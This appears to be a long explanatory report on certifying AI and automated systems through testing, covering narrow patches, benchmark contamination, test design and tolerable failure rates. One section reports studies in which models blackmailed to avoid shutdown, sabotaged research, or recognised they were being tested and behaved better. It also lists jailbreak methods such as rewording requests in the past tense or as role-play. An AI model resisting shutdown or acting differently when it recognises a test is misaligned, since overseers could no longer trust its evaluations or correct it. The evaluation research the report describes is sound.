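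For example, suppose the regulator thinks the old assistant's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. If the same were true of the new version, 100 clean trials would leave only a 0.7% chance that it exceeded the 1% limit, because an assistant that fails 5% of the time would almost certainly have failed by then. But suppose the update would reduce a 5% rate to 1.1% and leave a 0.1% rate unchanged. The new version is then no worse in either case and much better in one, but a clean run is weaker evidence that it meets the limit. An assistant with a 1.1% failure rate often gets through 100 trials without failing, so the chance that the new version exceeds the limit is 27%.

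Littlewood and colleagues calculated how large the effect can be when the old system has an expected failure rate of about one in 1,000. The table compares the new system's expected failure rate under the tempting method with the highest expected rate it could have if it were certain to be no worse than the old system.

| Clean trials on the new system | Old system's distribution used as the starting belief | Worst case if the new system is no worse |
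|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 12,100 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 112,000 | 1 in 38,000 |

The two methods give the same result before any testing, but the gap between their results widens with every failure-free trial. The tempting method is therefore most misleading when the new system's own record is strongest.

#### When the old record does count

How much the old version's record helps depends on why the new version is believed to be better. A regulator might be 90% sure of the improvement because the company now uses better methods, which usually produce better systems. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) shows that more good evidence about the old version can then reduce confidence in the new one. In the paper's example, which uses the cautious form of Bayesian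 inference described earlier, confidence begins to fall after about 500 million failure-free demands on the old system. The remaining 10% of doubt may apply to the cases where the old system was exceptionally good and the new one is not, and such a case becomes more likely the longer the old system runs without a failure.

The problem disappears if the regulator is 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old version's failure rate was. If the old version has a very long failure-free record, that 90% can replace the starting confidence θ in the earlier formula for this cautious Bayesian method. With a goal of one in 1,000 and a limit of 1%, the new assistant again needs 83 clean trials instead of 299, but the regulator now has to justify 90% confidence in the update instead of in the assistant itself.

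Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor, so that the new system fails on only some of the demands that the old one failed on. The medication assistant could gain a filter that either leaves an answer alone or replaces it with advice to ask a pharmacist. If the filter works as designed, it cannot create a harmful answer, so the old evidence still applies. Retraining the model gives no such assurance, because it can change the answer to any question.

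#### Small losses over many updates

Regulators often ask only whether a new product is about as good as an old one. Littlewood and colleagues cite the FDA's simplified approval route for medical devices, which requires a new device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Under such a rule, changes that are each acceptable can together make a product unacceptable. If each update to the assistant is allowed to raise the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, ten updates can take it from 0.5% to 1.5%, past the limit of 1%.

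*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this gradual decline "bio-creep" and argues for controlling errors over the whole sequence of updates, because companies can modify software much more often than they can develop new drugs. The regulator can also stop the decline by holding every version to the original 1% limit, or by comparing each one with the first approved version instead of the latest.

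## Repairs that cover only the tested cases

How much a retest proves depends partly on how the company made its repairs. Suppose the medication assistant fails 20 of the regulator's 300 listed scenarios, all because it handles blood thinners badly. The company could retrain it on pharmacist-checked material about these drugs. Or it could just store a correct answer to each of the 20 questions, which would leave the assistant as unreliable as before on every other question about blood thinners. Each stored answer is a narrow patch, a repair that removes the failure on the tested case but leaves its cause in place.

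### What each repair costs the company

Say a patch costs £500 and retraining costs £400,000. Under a zero-failure rule with a fixed list, 20 patches cost £10,000 and earn the same approval as retraining. In general, patching is cheaper whenever

mk + L < G,

where m is the number of failed scenarios, k is the cost of a patch, G is the cost of a general repair, and L is what the company expects the remaining failures to cost it later, in lawsuits, recalls and lost customers.

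The approval scheme affects all of these. A company that knows the list can write its patches before the test, and pays for each patch only once if the regulator reuses the list. A deadline raises G, because six months of retraining could mean missing the launch. If nobody tracks harmful answers after approval, L is close to zero. At these prices and with no later penalty, the assistant would have to fail 800 listed scenarios before retraining became as cheap as patching.

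None of this requires dishonesty. A team with 20 known failures and two weeks until the retest will probably just work through the list.

If the questions are public, allowing some failures does not remove the incentive to repair only the tested cases. Suppose the regulator uses a benchmark of 500 published questions and requires an upper confidence bound below 3%, which permits eight failures. A company whose assistant fails 28 questions must patch 20 of them to pass, as before. It can also choose the 20 easiest to patch and leave the eight hardest alone.

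### Training a model on imitations of the test

Anthropic has measured how far this kind of repair carries over to other situations. Earlier research had found that models from several companies would sometimes misbehave in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged the model's rate of misbehaviour over three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

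| Extra training material | Amount, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Imitations of the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Imitations in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

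Showing the model good behaviour in about 10,000 similar scenarios had surprisingly little effect, even on the tests those scenarios imitated. Including the reasons for good behaviour had much more effect. In the advice conversations, another copy of Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

A regulator who saw only the three tests could not have told the last two models apart. The model trained on advice did better on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on imitations of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. They consider this kind of training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

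Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on imitation scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the broader training instead. The two models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. Those experiments used only one company's small and medium-sized models. An automated audit also covers only a finite set of situations.

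The problem persists in newer models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Still, a developer who works towards known tests can produce a general repair. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to raise scores on public safety benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once without damaging the model's general abilities, which probably made it harder to succeed with a repair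 that suits only one test.

### Published answers in a coding benchmark

A developer can also benefit from a public test without trying to. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model reads a description of a real fault and changes the code, and the project's tests are then run to check whether the change works. The original programmers' fixes are public, so a company that trains its model on public code can easily train it on the answers.

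OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI probed three models, one of its own and one each from Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's model needed only a task's identification number to do this.

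OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its earlier models often failed, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a good programmer who chose another name would fail. A zero-failure rule based on this benchmark would therefore have rejected nearly every model that had learned to program well without seeing the answers, and the models most likely to pass would have been those that had memorised them.

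The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. When Epoch AI runs the test, it deletes each project's later history so that the model cannot look up the fix, but this cannot remove what the model learned in training.

The best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Coding models improved greatly over that period, but the scores alone cannot show how much of the rise came from skill and how much from exposure to the answers.

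A change that passes sound tests may still be a poor repair. The evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review changes written by several models. METR reported in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the maintainers would have rejected many changes that the benchmark counted as successes.

### Products that recognise the test

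Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product tailored to its approval test. American regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software could detect this test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

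When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that its engineers had realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter American limits and would also sell well enough. In the terms used above, G was very high. L was also very high, including $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, but the company had been selling the cars for years before it incurred those losses. An emissions limit applies to a total over the whole test, so this was not a zero-failure rule, but Volkswagen could exploit it because the test was predictable. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Since 2017, the European Union has required a road test for new models.

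Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognise the test, but a language model can learn to do so without anyone intending it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. When researchers partly suppressed the model's internal recognition that it was being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Anthropic had trained the model on imitation scenarios, which may have taught it what a test looks like.

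### Fresh samples and ways to flatter them

A fresh random sample removes most of the advantage of patching. Suppose the fault with blood thinners makes the assistant fail on 2% of patients' questions. Twenty stored answers hardly change that rate, so the patched assistant has only a 0.2% chance of passing a test of 299 new questions. A retrained assistant with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. But if the fault affected only one question in 2,000, the patched assistant would pass 86% of the time, and the company would have little reason to retrain it.

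The company can also lower the measured failure rate without making any answer safer, for example by testing on patients who ask fewer of the questions the assistant tends to fail. Suppose the assistant fails on 4% of questions from patients who take five or more medicines and 0.2% of questions from everyone else. If the first group asks a quarter of all questions, the overall failure rate is 1.15%, which is above the 1% limit. The company might offer the regulator a log from its own trial of younger volunteers, in which patients on five or more medicines asked only a tenth of the questions. The failure rate in that log is 0.58%. Under the plan that allows five failures in 1,049 trials, the chance of approval rises from 2% to 43%. The regulator can prevent this by collecting the questions from pharmacies itself.

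Another way is to dilute the hard cases with easy ones. If the assistant fails on 2% of medical questions, the company could add a button for asking when the pharmacy opens. Once 60% of questions are about opening hours, the failure rate per question falls to 0.8%, below the limit, though patients receive as many harmful answers as before. The regulator should therefore count only medical questions, or set the limit per patient.

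An overall limit also gives the company little reason to help small groups. Suppose 1% of questions concern babies and the assistant fails on a fifth of them, which adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If improving answers for adults would cut that rate by the same amount for less money, the company has a financial reason to do that instead and leave the babies at risk.

#### Separate limits for each group

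The regulator could require the assistant to meet the 1% limit in every group separately. Ten groups with 299 clean trials each would require 2,990 trials, or about 500 hours of scoring. An assistant that exceeds the limit in any group has at most a 5% chance of approval, because it must pass that group's test.

However, even a good assistant, with a failure rate of 0.1% in every group, would complete all ten clean runs only 5% of the time. Allowing five failures in 1,049 trials per group raises its chance of passing to 99%, but scoring then takes about 1,750 hours. The regulator must also find enough questions for each group, and the pharmacists would have to sort roughly 30,000 to collect 299 about babies. Separate limits are therefore easier to justify for a few groups at particular risk than for every group someone can name.

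### Secret cases, variants and explanations

A regulator might write a secret bank of 3,000 questions and draw 300 at random for each test, instead of paying for new ones every time. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold such test sets under controlled access, because developers eventually reach near-perfect scores on public ones.

The question bank gradually stops being secret if the regulator shows companies their questions after each test and the companies share them. After ten tests, companies would know about 65% of the bank. A company that fixed its assistant's answers to every known question could lower its measured failure rate from 2% to 0.7%, while patients would still receive harmful answers to 2% of their questions. To prevent this, the regulator would have to replace every question it disclosed. Replacing only the questions that an assistant failed would gradually make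 the bank easier for that assistant.

A cheaper method is to generate variants of known cases, much as the American braking standard varies the conditions before a test so that a car cannot detect that it is being tested. If each of the 20 failed scenarios could appear in any of 100 wordings, storing answers to all 2,000 versions would cost £1 million, more than retraining. But the company can also generate variants and train on them. Training on thousands of Anthropic's imitation scenarios, which were variants of this kind, produced a model that did well on the test but no better on separate audits.

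The regulator therefore needs variants that differ in more than their details. Kaur distinguishes between refusing particular wordings of a harmful request and reliably avoiding the harm. Attackers have got past models that only refuse particular wordings. They did so by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. Kaur suggests reporting how much more often new types of attack succeed than known ones. For the medication assistant, the regulator could keep some types of variation out of its published examples, such as questions from a carer or questions that mention the drug only by its brand name.

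#### Requiring the company to explain the cause

The regulator could also ask the company why the assistant failed, and then test the explanation. If the company blames the way the assistant handles blood thinners, the regulator can put 50 new questions about blood thinners to both the old and the repaired versions. If the old version fails 20 and the repaired one fails none, the explanation looks right and the repair works beyond the original cases. If the company had only stored answers to the original questions, the repaired version would also fail about 20. If the old version passed nearly all 50, the company would have misidentified the cause.

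This test catches narrow patches that an ordinary random sample would miss, because failures are common among the questions the regulator chooses even when the fault affects only one question in 2,000 overall. Passing all 50 questions gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate for blood thinners, so it does not replace the main test.

Finding the cause can be difficult in a language model. Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible explanations for the blackmail and, after varying the training data, concluded that the main cause was a gap in the model's safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and included no cases in which the model used tools to act on its own. A regulator could ask for experiments like these. Reading the model's written reasoning may be a poor substitute, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than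 earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Contesting a secret test

A company that fails a secret test may reasonably ask to see the question and challenge the scoring, since even carefully checked tests can contain errors. Three expert programmers checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, yet they left dozens of bad ones in. In a secret test, such errors could last much longer because fewer people could find them. They matter most under a zero-failure rule. If the pharmacists wrongly marked one safe answer in 500 as harmful, they would reject a flawless assistant in 45% of 299-question tests.

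Secrecy can also shield the people who run a test from scrutiny. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticises AI companies for advertising scores on internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI, for example, reported 73.1% for its GPT-5.5 model on an internal coding test without disclosing the test's contents or how it was vetted. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail showing how people reviewed the test, what they removed and how they limited leaks.

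Most of that information can be public while the questions stay secret. The regulator can publish its definition of a harmful answer, the population it samples from, its scoring rules and a set of retired questions. Before the test, it can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. A company that fails should see the questions it failed and be able to appeal to pharmacists who did not score the original test. Each refusal therefore uses up some questions, but a company should not lose its approval because of an error it had no chance to find.

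### Keeping known failures on a list

A fixed list remains useful for checking that a known danger has not returned. Suppose the assistant once told a patient that ibuprofen was safe to take with warfarin, and the company corrected the error. An update that brought the error back could easily pass the random test, because a random sample usually misses rare questions, and the regulator would have approved a danger it already knew about.

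Programmers guard against this with regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. SWE-bench includes them, so a model's change must fix the described fault and leave the project's other functions intact.

Narrow patches do less damage to a list used for this purpose. Even a stored answer protects the next patient who asks that exact question, provided the regulator doesn't treat it as evidence about other questions. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly against some narrow faults, such as susceptibility to a particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). The regulator can also ask about warfarin and ibuprofen in several new wordings each time, so that the company has to correct the advice itself and not just the response to one wording.

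When an assistant's answers vary from run to run, a longer list makes it more likely to fail at least one question. If it fails each question one time in 1,000, it has an 18% chance of failing at least one on a list of 200, compared with 2% on a list of 20. The regulator should therefore reserve the list for failures that could kill or seriously injure someone.

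## Choosing the failure rate to tolerate

A regulator who limits harmful answers about medicines to 1%, and deadly ones to one in a million, should be able to justify those figures, because testing can only show that an assistant meets them. Regulators in other fields have based limits on how severe a failure would be and on how often people or older machines fail at the same job. Decision theory offers another method, weighing the harm of approving a bad system against the harm of delaying a good one.

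### Severity classes in aviation

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliner manufacturers, sorts failures into five classes by the severity of their effects. Failures with worse effects must be rarer.

| Class | Typical effect on people | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
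| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. They therefore wanted system failures to cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible catastrophic failure was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had at most 100 and gave each an equal share, one per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed to it,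 along with other safety rules, have proved acceptably safe in service.

These limits apply to failures of an aircraft's functions, such as the loss of flight control. Nobody assigns a failure rate to the software itself. Developers instead follow a prescribed process of reviews, tests and record-keeping, which is stricter where a failure would do more harm. The guidelines in use in 2011 set 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 28 for software whose failure would be minor (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*).

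Rushby points out that most of the objectives concern whether the program does what its requirements specify, and it is unclear how more evidence of that shows a lower failure rate. One answer is that the evidence raises the probability that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. If an assessor is 99% sure the program is perfect, and thinks an imperfect version would fail at most once in ten million hours, the overall probability of failure is at most one in a billion per hour.

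A severity scale protects passengers only if the manufacturer classifies each failure correctly. When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software, working as specified, repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of this software in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic.

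Machine learning makes it harder to rely on the development process. Durand, Dubois and Moss explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that a model learns its parameters from data, so developers cannot trace each requirement to a line of code. They propose assigning a machine-learning function, such as finding the runway in camera images, both a level of development rigour and a failure probability measured across the conditions it will operate in.

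The medication regulator could borrow aviation's severity classes and set separate limits for answers that cause discomfort, answers that put a patient in hospital and answers that kill. Aviation's figures would not transfer, because they come from the accident record of 1960s airliners.

### Comparison with human performance

The regulator could instead base the tolerated failure rate on how often the people who do the work now fail. Suppose pharmacists answer 3,000 patients' questions, and other pharmacists score the answers without knowing who wrote them. If 15 answers are harmful, the observed failure rate is 0.5%, but the 95% lower bound on the true rate is about 0.31%. A cautious regulator would hold the assistant to the lower figure, which requires about 970 trials without a failure instead of the 598 required for 0.5%.

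The tolerable failure rate depends on which people the regulator compares the system with. The American road death rate includes deaths caused by drunk and exhausted drivers, so a driverless car could match it and still be more dangerous than a sober, rested driver. For an AI assistant that advises patients, the limit also depends on what they would do without it. Late at night, the alternative may be a web search or a guess, so an assistant somewhat worse than a pharmacist could still prevent harm.

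Averages can also hide a difference in severity. An assistant might give harmful answers less often than pharmacists do but deadly ones more often, so the regulator should compare the two separately for each class of harm. This is difficult for deadly answers, because 3,000 answers from pharmacists would probably include none.

Some uses of AI have no human record to start from. Levy and Perl's examples are emergency response and urgent medical triage, where people have acted on instinct and society has never agreed how often they may be wrong.

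### Weighing the costs of a wrong decision

Kaur uses decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to work out how much evidence a regulator should demand. Approval is the better choice when

P(unsafe) × cost of a false approval ≤ P(safe) × cost of a needless delay.

The regulator should therefore approve the system when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than the loss from a needless delay divided by the loss from a false approval.

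Suppose the medication regulator estimates that a false approval would cost £10 million in harm to patients and a needless delay would cost £100,000. The odds that the assistant is unsafe must then be no higher than 1 to 100. The regulator starts with even odds between an unsafe assistant, which fails on 1% of questions, and a safe one, which fails on 0.5%. Each clean trial multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, so the number of clean trials required is

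n ≥ ln(1/100) / ln(0.99/0.995) = 914.1,

or 915 in practice. After 299 clean trials, the odds would still be about 1 to 4.5. Approving at that point would make sense only if a false approval cost no more than 4.5 times as much as a needless delay.

The number of clean trials needed also depends on the starting odds. A regulator who initially saw a 20% chance that the assistant was unsafe would need 639, and one who saw an 80% chance would need 1,190. Under this method, a failure doubles the odds that the assistant is unsafe, but another 138 clean trials would cancel that increase, so approval is still possible.

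Misjudging the costs has a fairly small effect on the size of the test. If a false approval really cost 1,000 times as much as a delay, the regulator would need 1,372 clean trials, about 50% more. Reducing the unacceptable failure rate from 1% to 0.1% makes the test about ten times as long. Kaur's method does not help the regulator choose that rate, because it requires the rate as an input.

#### Deriving the rate itself from costs

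A related calculation does produce a rate. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, asks when a person should check the output of software that reads invoices and bank statements. Checking costs less on average than accepting the output when the probability of an error exceeds

r + c/H,

where r is the probability that an error remains after the check, c is the cost of the check, and H is the cost of an error.

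If a pharmacist's check costs £5, a harmful answer costs £2,000 on average, and one answer in 1,000 is still harmful after checking, the assistant should answer patients unchecked only if its failure rate is at most 0.35%. This threshold is the 0.1% failure rate after checking plus 0.25%, which is £5 divided by £2,000. If a harmful answer costs £2 million instead, the threshold falls to just above 0.1%. When failures are very costly, the unchecked assistant must therefore be about as reliable as one whose answers a pharmacist checks.

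Both methods add together losses that fall on different people. Patients bear most of the harm from a false approval, while the company bears much of the loss from a delay. The regulator must also assign a value to injury and death, and the result can depend heavily on that value.

### Rates and total harm

A limit of one failure in 10,000 permits 100,000 failures over a billion uses. The regulator could instead start from the total number of failures it will tolerate and calculate the rate from that. If patients will ask 50 million questions a year and the regulator will tolerate at most five deadly answers in that time, the limit is one in ten million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 30 million trials without a deadly answer.

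A fixed failure rate allows more failures as use grows. Rushby derives the aviation figure another way, starting with 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in all. With 100 possible catastrophic failures, each at a rate of one in a billion per hour, the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's life is about one. But manufacturers now build thousands of aircraft of the same type. A fleet of 5,000 used in the same way could have about 50 catastrophes without any system exceeding its limit. The actual record is far better, presumably because most of these failures are much rarer than the limit allows.

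Whether the permitted failure rate should fall as use grows depends on the limit's purpose. If the aim is to do patients more good than harm and the average answer does so, ten times as many answers do ten times as much net good, and the regulator has no reason to change the rate. But the rate must fall as the number of answers rises if the aim is to cap the number of deaths from one product.

### Harms that should have no permitted rate

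Some people reject any permitted rate for the worst harms. In the dispute over automatic braking, NHTSA called it "unacceptable at any speed under any conditions" for a car to hit someone. It estimated that even an impact at 5 mph or less has a 75% chance of causing a minor injury and a 1% chance of causing a serious injury or worse.

The objection is partly about what a regulator has the right to do to individuals. A patient who dies after following the assistant's advice did not agree to be one of the permitted deaths, and may have gained nothing from the convenience other patients enjoyed. A published limit may also give the company a reason to stop improving its product once the product meets it.

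The usual reply is that refusing to name a tolerable failure rate doesn't make it zero. Lonkar notes that a test with no errors never gives an upper bound of zero on the error rate. A zero-failure rule therefore still tolerates some failures, at a rate nobody has stated or defended.

NHTSA's braking standard does not require automatic braking to work at 10 km/h or below, and Volkswagen and Toyota argued that the agency had therefore accepted contact at those speeds. NHTSA answered that it had based the threshold on what the technology could do, since none of the systems it tested worked below 5 km/h, and that drivers have more time to react at low speed. The agency can consistently call such a collision unacceptable while admitting that it cannot yet require manufacturers to prevent it, but the standard still leaves some collisions unprevented.

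However, the reply works only against someone who thinks that a clean test rules out failure. Another regulator might accept that every approved assistant will sometimes fail, yet refuse to approve one after watching it give a deadly answer, because the regulator now knows about a particular danger, can order the company to fix it, and would share responsibility for any death it later caused.

Aviation regulators take a similar position, in addition to setting numerical limits. The FAA does not accept a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be, unless it is so implausible that no experienced person would expect it. A calculated rate of one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

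A regulator that tolerates no observed failures must still choose a minimum number of trials, because a longer test is more likely to reveal a failure. An assistant that gives a deadly answer to one in 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of getting through 100 trials without one, but only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. Without a minimum, the company would have an incentive to ask for a short test. Once the regulator sets one, anyone can calculate the failure rate that the test is likely to miss.

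Refusing certification can also do harm. Pharmacists occasionally give deadly advice, but nobody closes every pharmacy in response. The case for refusing is strong when the company can repair the fault in a few weeks, but much weaker when no repair is available and patients would have to rely on something that fails more often.

### Who should set the number

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it, and publish both before testing. The testers would only verify whether the system complied. The developer could run the tests, but outsiders could repeat them against the same published figures.

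Levy and Perl compare choosing a tolerable failure rate to setting a speed limit. Society accepts that some people will die at the permitted speed because it also values getting around, though it rarely says so. They consider a published failure rate more honest. The people it affects could challenge it, and the authority could revise it as circumstances changed.

This arrangement should prevent a company from choosing a limit that its product already meets, or from relaxing the limit after a bad result. But the company could still influence the outcome through the range of conditions, which Levy and Perl want regulators and developers to define together. If the company persuaded the regulator to leave out questions about babies, it could make the test easier without changing the published rate. The authority therefore needs to control the definition of a failure and the population of cases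 as well as the limit.

Levy and Perl call for public deliberation but do not otherwise say how the authority should choose the rate. In their own example, an automatic braking system, they adopt aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours. Aviation's limit is roughly 270 times stricter than that, even if every braking failure killed someone. Society might want such a strict limit for braking systems, but the aviation figure was derived from Concorde and is not evidence of that.

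### Limits for several harms at once

A regulator concerned with several classes of harm needs a separate limit for each, because a single score can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose questions about drug combinations count for 10% of an overall score. An assistant that gets all of them wrong and everything else right scores 90% and beats one that gets 85% of every kind of question right. Lonkar therefore recommends using an overall score only to rank systems that have already met every critical limit.

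Testing many limits raises the chance of a mistake somewhere. If the regulator publishes upper bounds for 20 harms, and each bound independently has a 5% chance of being too low, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them is. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, the regulator can divide the 5% allowance equally, so that each bound has only a 0.25% chance of being wrong. For a limit of 1%, the clean run then rises from 299 trials to

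ln(0.0025) / ln(0.99) = 596.1,

or 597 trials for each harm. If the pharmacists can check every answer for all 20 harms, the same 597 questions will do for all of them. If each harm needs its own questions, the total rises from 5,980 trials to 11,940, which would take nearly 2,000 hours to score.

The regulator needs this stricter standard only if people will rely on the whole set of published bounds. If the regulator is only deciding whether to approve or refuse, 299 trials without a failure are enough for each harm, just as they are with separate limits for patient groups.

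Requiring 20 failure-free runs of 597 trials also makes the test very hard for good products to pass. To have a 95% chance of passing all 20, an assistant would need a failure rate of about one in 233,000 for each harm, over 2,000 times lower than the limit.

The regulator can divide the allowance unequally, provided it fixes the shares before testing. Suppose 19 of the limits are 1% and one, for deadly answers, is one in 10,000. With equal shares, the deadly-answer limit requires 59,912 clean trials. If the regulator gives that limit four of the five percentage points and divides the remaining point equally among the other 19, the requirement falls to 32,188 trials, while the requirement for each of the others rises only from 597 to 752.

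## Approval schemes that combine the two rules

A regulator who sets a separate limit for each class of harm can also apply a different rule to each. The regulator can require the system to pass every test on a list of known dangers, use a random sample to estimate the rate of lesser errors, and require checks after release for problems that both tests missed. Approval schemes for vehicles, medical devices and AI prescribing already combine these elements in different proportions.

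### Collisions that count as failures

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Its central requirement, as reproduced by Lexploria, is that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". This is a zero-failure rule for a set of situations that nobody could list in full. The manufacturer therefore runs the car through some listed tests, and inspectors examine the manufacturer's safety analysis to cover the conditions those tests leave out.

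The regulation allows a crash only if it was not "preventable". *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that, for three types of motorway event, the regulation uses two models to identify the crashes a system should avoid. A car can hit another vehicle and still comply if the situation was too difficult. Most rules that allow failures limit their number, but this one allows them based on how difficult the situation was.

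In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed adding requirements that the system be free of unreasonable risk and that manufacturers report critical incidents, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). This would add a limit on overall risk to the ban on preventable collisions.

### Listed scenarios and a fatality rate in one European rule

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that need no driver, such as shuttles within a set area, lorries on fixed routes and cars that park themselves. It lists scenarios the vehicle must handle. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. If an obstacle hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The American braking standard forbids any contact in its own test with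 a hidden pedestrian.

For a car that cuts in, a formula separates the collisions the vehicle must avoid from those it may not be able to. It must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, as the other car enters its lane, is more than

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the speed at which the gap is closing, ρ is the 0.1 seconds the vehicle may take to start braking, τ is the 0.3 seconds it may take to reach full braking, and β is the full deceleration of 6 m/s². If the gap is closing at 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. A collision with a car that cuts in closer than that is not automatically a failure.

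Manufacturers must also write their own scenarios for other foreseeable dangers. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) suggest that they build them by combining features such as road layout, weather and the behaviour of other road users, and add new features when accidents or test drives reveal them. Manufacturers would estimate probabilities only after generating the scenarios, so that nobody drops a scenario just because it sounds implausible.

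The vehicle must pass the scenarios, and the manufacturer must also show that it will pose no more risk than a human-driven one, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A shuttle that was safer than a human-driven bus on average but more dangerous to cyclists would not qualify.

A footnote suggests limiting the overall risk to one death per ten million hours of operation, based on European accident data. That is a little over a third of the American road death rate, assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred vehicles running day and night.

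#### Estimating the risk before approval

Ciuffo and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the risk sooner. The manufacturer can simulate the scenarios and weight each result by how often its scenario occurs. It can rerun recorded trips with the current software and count the collisions that would have happened. It can also divide a serious failure into the smaller faults that must coincide to cause it, and measure how often each fault occurs on the road.

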